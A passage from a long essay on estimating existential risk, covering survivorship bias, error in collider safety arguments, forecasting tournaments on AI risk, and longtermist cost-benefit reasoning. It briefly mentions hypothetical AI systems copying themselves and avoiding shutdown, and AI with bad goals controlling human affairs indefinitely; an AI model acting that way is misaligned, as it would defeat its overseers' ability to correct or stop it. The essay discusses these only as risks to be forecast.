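Anyone who studies the past will find that their own species has avoided extinction, however dangerous the world is. A long record of survival might therefore reflect luck rather than safety.

Suppose that half of 10,000 planets suffer a great catastrophe, and that scientists later appear on only a tenth of those planets but on all the others. Of the 5,500 planets with scientists, only 500, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. Scientists who treat their own planet's history as typical will therefore underestimate the risk more than fivefold. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that we tend to underestimate catastrophic risks for this reason. Its main example is the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of extinction that led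 to human beings, so we should expect to find one of that size in our past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this effect could distort their ceiling. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the first ceiling rises by a factor of less than two, however rare the step is, because in a very dangerous world the few species that take the step must do so quickly. For example, if a species typically lasted 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to appear, the few species that developed science would do so after about 1,000 years, so their history would be much shorter than ours.

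The ceiling fails if science had almost no chance of developing until humans had existed for nearly 200,000 years, because anyone able to ask about the risk would then have a long history, however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because human development seems to have involved a good deal of chance. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

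*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) goes further and denies that the effect biases estimates from the historical record at all. One reason to sympathise with this view is that dangerous worlds contain fewer observers, so our existence, if it counts as evidence, suggests that our world is fairly safe. That would counteract the bias, but philosophers disagree about whether our existence does count as evidence. For natural extinction, the answer makes little difference, because the possible bias is small unless science was almost certain to develop late.

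### Short records and long periods

The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and by the same method, a yearly extinction risk of 2.8 per cent would give a 10 per cent chance of surviving the 81 years since then. That risk would mean a 94 per cent chance of extinction over a century, so this short record rules out very little. There is no useful record for AI systems able to threaten humanity.

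Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest ceiling for natural causes. But Kennedy's figure was a rough guess and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, so this calculation is no firmer than Ord's.

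A steady yearly risk *f* accumulates as the chance of mining at the New Mexico waste site does. Over *T* years, the total probability is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a risk of 1 per cent a year becomes 63.4 per cent over a century. A one-in-six risk over a century is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year, or 1 in 550.

A small yearly rate can therefore imply a large long-term risk that is easy to overlook. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern gave slightly less weight to later generations because they might never exist, and set the yearly chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent. Over a century that comes to 9.5 per cent. Stern chose the rate as a modelling assumption, so he was not forecasting a nearly one in ten chance of extinction by 2106.

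The formula also overstates the risk if we put in an average of several possible rates. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, and each is equally likely. The risk over a century is then 9.5 per cent in one case and 85 per cent in the other, which averages 47 per cent. Putting the average yearly risk of 1 per cent into the formula gives 63 per cent. The formula treats *f* as known, but someone who is unsure of it should lower their estimate with each safe decade.

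Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. If the risk were one in six in every century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and almost no chance of lasting a hundred. So anyone who accepts Ord's figure and expects a very long future must believe, as Ord does, that the risk will fall a long way and stay low. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert on their bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that he sees too little evidence for such a fall and doesn't think the present risk is very high either.

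### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Scientists can sometimes calculate the risk of an unprecedented disaster from theory. When physicists built new particle colliders, some people feared that a collision might create a black hole or a kind of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated that the risk was tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

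P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, while the chance that the argument is sound and the disaster still happens is about one in a billion. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

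A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They sort the possible mistakes into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin relied on incomplete theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

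In their paper on natural extinction, Ord, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall put the chance of surviving 200,000 years with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 at 1 in 200 million, but their formula gives about 1 in 485 million. The error does not affect their conclusion.

Ord and colleagues apply their method to two colliders, one of them at Brookhaven in New York. Its safety case relied on a calculation that put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there was a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. Physicists had been reassured that the Earth had survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time. But people can only find themselves on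 a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. Correcting a flaw can therefore lower the estimate, although nobody could have known beforehand that it would in this case.

The second case was the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society will accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument.

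The method's weak point is the chance of disaster given a flaw, because Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million reduces the total from one in a million to two in a billion. A flaw in an argument for safety also just returns us to where we were before the physicists wrote their report, and is not an argument for danger. Few people would have given a 0.15 per cent chance that a new machine would destroy the planet. Ord and colleagues accept something like this for everyday acts. They see no reason to worry about dropping a pencil, because without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

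They also accept that allowing for possible errors lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent, but there is an even chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 0.1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 5 per cent. The method is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in six.

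The best remedy is several independent arguments. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes had three, and all three would have to fail before there was cause for worry. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

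### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI and engineered pandemics account for most of Ord's total, and researchers have neither a long record nor a well-tested theory for these risks. They can still ask many informed people for estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that an ordinary forecasting tournament suits this purpose badly, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right and few short-term events clearly indicate the long-run outcome.

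The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this problem with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts, mostly on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament's superforecasters and experts first made their own forecasts, then debated in separate online groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and revised their forecasts. There were 59 questions, which the institute later counted as 172, presumably by treating different dates or parts of a question separately.

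The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would be settled soon. For long-term questions, they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The bonuses encourage people to take other views seriously, but they can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent. "Catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for extinction were much lower. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the different environments where people live, and overcome their attempts to respond.

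| | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |

Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, so one would expect Ord's figures to be somewhat higher than the superforecasters'. This difference in definition does not explain why Ord and the superforecasters rank the dangers so differently. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, while Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

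### Why few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that four months of argument would bring the two sides together. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to reach good shared estimates. But few participants, even the most active, changed their minds much.

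Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The superforecasters may have been just as stubborn in the other direction.

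People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear disasters. These dangers share some causes, such as poor cooperation between governments, but the pattern could also mean that some people are generally more inclined to expect disaster.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken existential risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Several participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One remembered spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought written comments were a poor way to change anyone's mind and had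 wanted to set up calls.

In a separate survey of the public, people gave answers about a million times lower when the researchers asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, since they know more about the subject or are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for them and still matter a great deal. Until someone tests how much the wording affects these groups, it is hard to know how far an answer like 0.38 per cent reflects a person's beliefs and how far it reflects the form of the question.

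### Scoring the first answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions were about AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better, on average, than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule,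 and it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The four questions covered scores on three tests of language models and the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

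The experts' greater accuracy on these four questions is only weak evidence that they were also right to worry more about AI. The questions all reflect the same burst of progress, so they count for less than four separate successes. They also concern what AI can do, and a superforecaster could have been wrong about that but right that capable AI is unlikely to kill everyone. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

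The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters shared a view about the long run, and found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of any of the risks by 2100. Readers therefore cannot choose between 6 per cent and 1 per cent in the most obvious way, by trusting whoever did better on the questions that have closed. More questions will close in 2030, and accuracy over eight years may be more informative than accuracy over two or three.

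### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed about the danger from AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the danger. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

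Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse so severe that the world economy or population stays below a very low level for a million years. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics. Part of this small convergence was unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

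The project's main aim was to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

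The arithmetic shows why a single answer changes so little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, she has to raise her estimate to 29.7 per cent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25 per cent. The event would change her estimate a lot, but she thinks it is unlikely. If people expected the answer to a question to bring their estimates closer together, their estimates would already be closer.

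The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. Asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. These estimates are close partly because the question included outcomes less extreme than extinction. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

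The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

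### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates like these. A probability can come from past frequencies, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. They argue that existential risk from AI has no suitable class of past cases and no such theory, which leaves only personal judgement. Stating a judgement as a number makes it look like a measurement, and in their subtitle they write that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They grant that waiting for concrete evidence may mean waiting too long, but reply that governments have to set priorities and, for example, do not worry much about alien invasions.

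The tournament is good evidence for their side. Two groups of intelligent people, with money at stake, gave estimates of extinction from AI that differed about eightfold. In the follow-up project, where the organisers had chosen people who disagreed, the estimates differed more than 150-fold. Nobody could show from past performance which group to believe. Some researchers rely on the numbers anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the risk of man-made pandemics, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard", while acknowledging that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagree substantially.

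Those who defend using the numbers reply that governments cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials, and managers still had to decide whether to go ahead. The probabilities needed for such decisions are often imprecise and disputed, and doing nothing is one of the options. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that people who give probabilities can be held to account, because others can check who has consistently been right about AI. This is a fair point about the next few years, but the tournament has so far found no link between short-term accuracy and any particular view of the long run.

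A decision also implies less about probability than this reply suggests. Suppose the British government values each of 70 million lives at £2 million, roughly as it does when it plans safer roads, so that losing all of them would cost £140 trillion. Suppose also that a safety rule would reduce the risk from AI by a tenth. If the rule costs £1 billion, it is worth having as long as the risk is above 0.007 per cent. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent are both well above that, so a minister can approve the rule without choosing between them. If the rule costs £500 billion, the risk has to be above 3.6 per cent, so the rule is worth having on the concerned group's estimate but not on the sceptics'. A minister who rejects the expensive rule may believe that the risk is below 3.6 per cent, or may think it wrong to impose such a cost on such poor evidence.

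Some of the sceptics made a similar point. One said that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem on cheap measures, although a rule that is useful only if the danger is real would pass the sceptics' test but not Narayanan and Kapoor's.

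They disagree about restrictive measures, such as strict limits on who may develop AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose these and think they would probably increase existential risk, but nobody can check that judgement about probabilities either. Estimates too unreliable to justify restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would backfire. Supporters of restrictions also need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. The "tenth" in the example above is an assumption, and nobody has a track record of estimating such reductions either.

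## Whether the size of the future outweighs our ignorance of it

The minister in the last example counted only people now living in Britain. Suppose she also counts future people equally, and expects 10,000 of them for each person alive today. The £500 billion safety rule is then worth having if the risk from AI is above about 0.0004 per cent, instead of 3.6 per cent. Even the sceptics' estimate is about 300 times as high, so it would hardly matter to her decision which group was right. Strong longtermists think something like this is true of many of our most important choices.

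### The argument for strong longtermism

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the best-known argument for this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give a shorter version with simpler numbers in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They argue that the future may hold far more people than the present, that consequences matter equally whenever they happen, and that some present actions predictably improve the distant future. They conclude that in many situations, the most important feature of an action is its effect on the world more than a century from now.

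To estimate the number of future people, they assume that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. They give humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting that long, because they think it would be hubris to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it won't. If 10 billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people is 0.001 × 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ people, or 100 trillion. Settling other solar systems could add many more.

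The 0.1 per cent is a bigger assumption than it looks. If the risk were constant, it would have to be about 1 in 145 million a year to leave a 0.1 per cent chance. Someone can still reach 0.1 per cent by giving a 1 in 1,000 credence to the risk falling to almost nothing, and much of the dispute is about whether that credence is reasonable.

To count consequences equally, we have to reject pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley think that if we could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred, we should clearly save the two. They accept that a pound is worth less in the future if people will be richer, but pain is just as bad whenever it happens. A pure discount of even 1 per cent a year would defeat their argument, since a death in 1,000 years would count for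 about a 21,000th of a death today. But the same discount implies that one death in Cleopatra's time mattered as much as 700 million deaths now, which is hard to believe.

Some people think welfare matters equally whenever people live but see no loss in happy people never being born, so they may not think extinction is very bad apart from the deaths it involves. Greaves and colleagues reply that extinction is only one of the lasting outcomes we can influence. Advanced AI systems with bad goals might control human affairs indefinitely, and a warmer climate might make people poorer for a very long time. Both outcomes would harm people who will exist anyway.

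They explain predictable influence with the example of a golf ball on a windy green. The ball rolls about unpredictably until it falls into a hole, where it stays. They call a condition like this a persistent state. Extinction is the clearest example, and survival is a weaker one. Someone who makes the ball less likely to fall into a bad hole has a lasting effect, even if she can't predict anything else about its path.

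For example, they cite Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. That reduction of one in two million, multiplied by 100 trillion expected future people, is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $400 each. They also suppose that £1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the best health charities save about four for that money. Matheny's figure at least relies on records of asteroid impacts, but the 0.001 per cent is only an assumption.

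Greaves and colleagues also argue from what would be best to what people must do. They accept that you need not ruin your clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but say you must wade in if the child is drowning, because you can then do far more good for little sacrifice. They think supporting longtermist projects is like saving the drowning child. The comparison holds only if the projects do far more good than the alternatives, which depends on whether anyone can predict their effects.

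### Predicting a difference

Many predictions about the distant future are easy but useless. In an early draft of his paper on longtermism, Tarsney points out that if you shine a laser into the sky, you can be fairly sure that some of its light will still be travelling through space in a billion years, and that it would not have been there otherwise. That difference is predictable but matters to nobody, whereas a longtermist needs an action that predictably improves the distant future.

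In a 2019 talk, Tarsney suggested that what makes a problem worth working on may also make it unpredictable. Initials carved deep into a remote rock may last thousands of years because nobody cares enough to remove them, but if you reform a government, other people will have strong reasons to undo or change the reform. He hadn't tested this idea systematically, but it is a good reason not to infer from the stability of rocks and galaxies that political reforms will last.

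Tarsney distinguishes two ways longtermists could be wrong about our influence on the distant future. There might be nothing anyone can do to improve it, or there might be effective actions that nobody can identify. He thinks the second is much more likely. Someone who knew the probable effects of every possible action could write a book of exact instructions for the right officials, with enough new mathematics and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Any of us could type that book if we knew what to write.

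### How a lasting difference fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tries to calculate whether the size of the future makes up for our limited ability to influence it. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk, for example by funding research on new pandemic diseases, with spending it on vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries. He treats the next thousand years as the near future and counts only the benefits of risk reduction that come later.

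Suppose an action raises the chance of some good and lasting state, such as the existence of a civilisation, by *p*, and each year in that state is worth *v* more than a year without it. Later events can cancel this difference, so that the state of the world no longer depends on the action. A catastrophe in the year 5000 might destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Or, if the action failed and humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually build a civilisation.

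If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The expected benefit in year *t* is therefore *p* × *v* × e^(−*rt*), and adding this up over all future years gives

*p* × *v* / *r*

The average wait for a cancelling event is 1/*r* years, so the action in effect gives a chance *p* of gaining 1/*r* years of value. A successful action is worth 1,000 years of *v* at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and 10,000 years at 1 in 10,000. Events in the year one million hardly matter in either case, however many people are alive then.

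This makes a large difference to the asteroid example. With 10 billion people in each century, *v* is 100 million lives a year. If *r* is 1 in 10,000, reducing the risk by one in two million is worth 500,000 future lives instead of 50 million. The system then costs $40,000 per life, about 13 times as much as saving a life with vitamin A. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, it costs $400,000 per life.

### Tarsney's numbers

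Tarsney deliberately chose figures unfavourable to longtermism. He assumed that if all of humanity spent a thousand years solely trying to survive, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week would put in about 10¹⁶ hours in that time. A million dollars buys perhaps 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. If each hour contributes equally, the million dollars raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

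This estimate is probably much too low, as Tarsney says, because an early hour of work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than an average one. He cites another estimate, that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would make *p* 10⁻⁷, five million times as high. He warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

He measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health. The vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,000, and he counts each life saved as 30 QALYs, so $1 million buys about 10,000 QALYs. For an Earth that goes on much as it is now, he sets *v* at 6 billion QALYs a year.

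He also considers a future in which people start to settle other stars in about a thousand years. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled, so the yearly value grows roughly as *t*³. Adding up *t*³ × e^(−*rt*) over all future years gives 6/*r*⁴, so a tenfold fall in *r* makes the action about ten thousand times as valuable, at least while people are still filling the Milky Way.

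| Yearly rate of cancelling events | QALYs from $1 million if people stay on Earth | QALYs from $1 million if people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 332 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 474 billion |

If people stay on Earth, reducing risk beats the 10,000 QALYs from vitamin A only if *r* is below about 1 in 83 million a year. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since even the chance that another intelligent species will evolve here may be higher. Even with no cancelling events for 500 million years, the grant would do only six times as much good as the vitamins. These results depend heavily on his harsh assumptions. If *p* were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 170 a year.

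If people settle other stars, the threshold is 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400 a year, which adds up to a risk of 1.3 per cent over a century. Ord's estimate for the present century, about 1 in 550 a year, is far above that threshold. The tournament superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is just below it, at about 1 in 7,800 a year. The comparison is rough, because Tarsney's rate applies after the year 3000 and includes the chance of a new civilisation replacing ours. Still, it shows that a longtermist using his figures needs the distant future to be much safer than many people in the field think the present is.

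Even when the longtermist option wins, most of its value may come fairly soon by cosmic standards. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 99 per cent of the value comes in the first million years. Tarsney concludes that we may have reason to be longtermists about thousands or millions of years but not billions or trillions.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Each calculation so far has used a single value of *r*, but nobody knows what *r* is. Someone who maximises expected value has to average the benefits over the possible values of *r*. The benefits differ so much that the most favourable possibilities dominate the average, even if she thinks they are very unlikely.

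Tarsney gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 to people settling other stars and, if they do, a credence of 1 in 1,000 to *r* being one in a million or less. He thinks lower credences would be overconfident. His credence that both are true is therefore one in a million, but if they are, the grant is about 47 million times as good as the vitamins, which makes it at least 47 times as good in expectation. When he adds further possibilities, such as stars that each power computers running 10²⁵ happy simulated minds, the grant becomes more than 100 billion times as good in expectation.

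These figures are misleading about what the donor is likely to achieve. In the simpler case, her grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, and the favourable possibilities that make it worthwhile have a credence of one in a million. The chance of both is about 1 in 50 billion billion. If she buys vitamins instead, she will probably save about 333 lives.

Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it prefers any chance of a prize, however small, to a guaranteed good, as long as the prize is large enough. Expected value theory is fanatical because a large enough prize makes up for any probability above zero. Philosophers also call such choices Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is enough reason to believe in God. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead offers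 to bring his victim a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for the wallet. The mugger can always promise a reward big enough to outweigh the victim's doubts.

Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to find a sensible rule that lets them. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain the difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain. She should presumably prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000, and then a 98 per cent chance of saving 100,000. After about 4,100 such trades, she has roughly a one in a billion billion chance of saving anybody. To avoid this, she has to refuse at least one trade, even though it would lower her chance of success by only a hundredth and save ten times as many people if it succeeded.

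Tarsney suggests measuring how Pascalian a choice is by ignoring more and more of the best and worst outcomes until the ranking of the options changes. On pessimistic assumptions, a longtermist's choice might depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. If *p* is 10⁻⁷ and a safe future in which humanity settles the stars is more likely than not, you might have to ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before the vitamins became the better option. So people who disagree about the facts will also disagree about whether the choice is fanatical.

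Tarsney's own alternative uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. A person may ignore tiny probabilities as long as she never picks a dominated option. This rule is stricter than it sounds, because nobody knows how much value the universe contains apart from their own choices. Adding this uncertainty to both options can make the one with the higher expected value dominate. Tarsney thinks this probably obliges even people who reject fanaticism to prefer reducing existential risk whenever it has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline and says other reasonable estimates might give the opposite answer.

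Tarsney shows that someone who maximises expected value can't reject longtermism just because long-range effects are hard to predict. But he reaches this result by giving small credences to futures we know almost nothing about. One reviewer suggested a credence as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the most extravagant ones, which would remove their influence. Tarsney replied that such a low credence was overconfident. That seems right, but neither had evidence that could determine the right credence.

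### Effects that shrink, cancel or occur to nobody

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, David Thorstad says he thinks people rarely face choices in which the long-term effects matter most. He accepts that the argument for longtermism may well succeed in a few cases, such as NASA's search for large asteroids.

One of his reasons is that the effects of most actions may shrink faster than the future grows. Economists have evidence that some effects last for centuries, though. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn reported in 2013 that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs tend to have less equal views about gender roles today. But Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind may be statistical accidents, because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons. Even if the effect of the plough is real, no early farmer could have predicted it,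 and a lasting effect supports the longtermist's case only if somebody could have foreseen it.

Good and bad effects may also cancel out. Suppose a new constitution has a 30 per cent chance of making a country better governed in 500 years, and a 29.9 per cent chance of making it worse governed to the same degree. It will probably make a difference, but its expected benefit is only a thousandth of that of a certain success. Tarsney answers a similar worry by arguing that almost exact cancellation would be an improbable coincidence. This is a strong reply if the stakes are astronomical, since even a billionth of 100 trillion lives is 100,000 lives. But the donor would still have to know whether the remainder was positive or negative, and philosophers call people who can't tell *clueless*.

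People may also fail to think of the best options. If one grant in 1,000 has large and predictable long-term benefits, a donor who considers 20 grants at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding one. Real donors do better because they search deliberately, but nobody knows how much better. They can also save their money for future people who know more, as Greaves and colleagues suggest. Tarsney notes that this also requires predicting that nobody will seize the fund and that the right people will end up with it. A fund with a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

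### When every century is dangerous

Thorstad's most surprising objection is that a high level of existential risk can weaken the case for reducing it. He makes it in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

0.8*v* + 0.8²*v* + 0.8³*v* + … = 4*v*

Now suppose somebody removes all the risk from the present century and leaves later centuries as they were. Humanity is certain to survive this century, worth *v*, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4*v*. The future is now worth 5*v*, a gain of one century's value.

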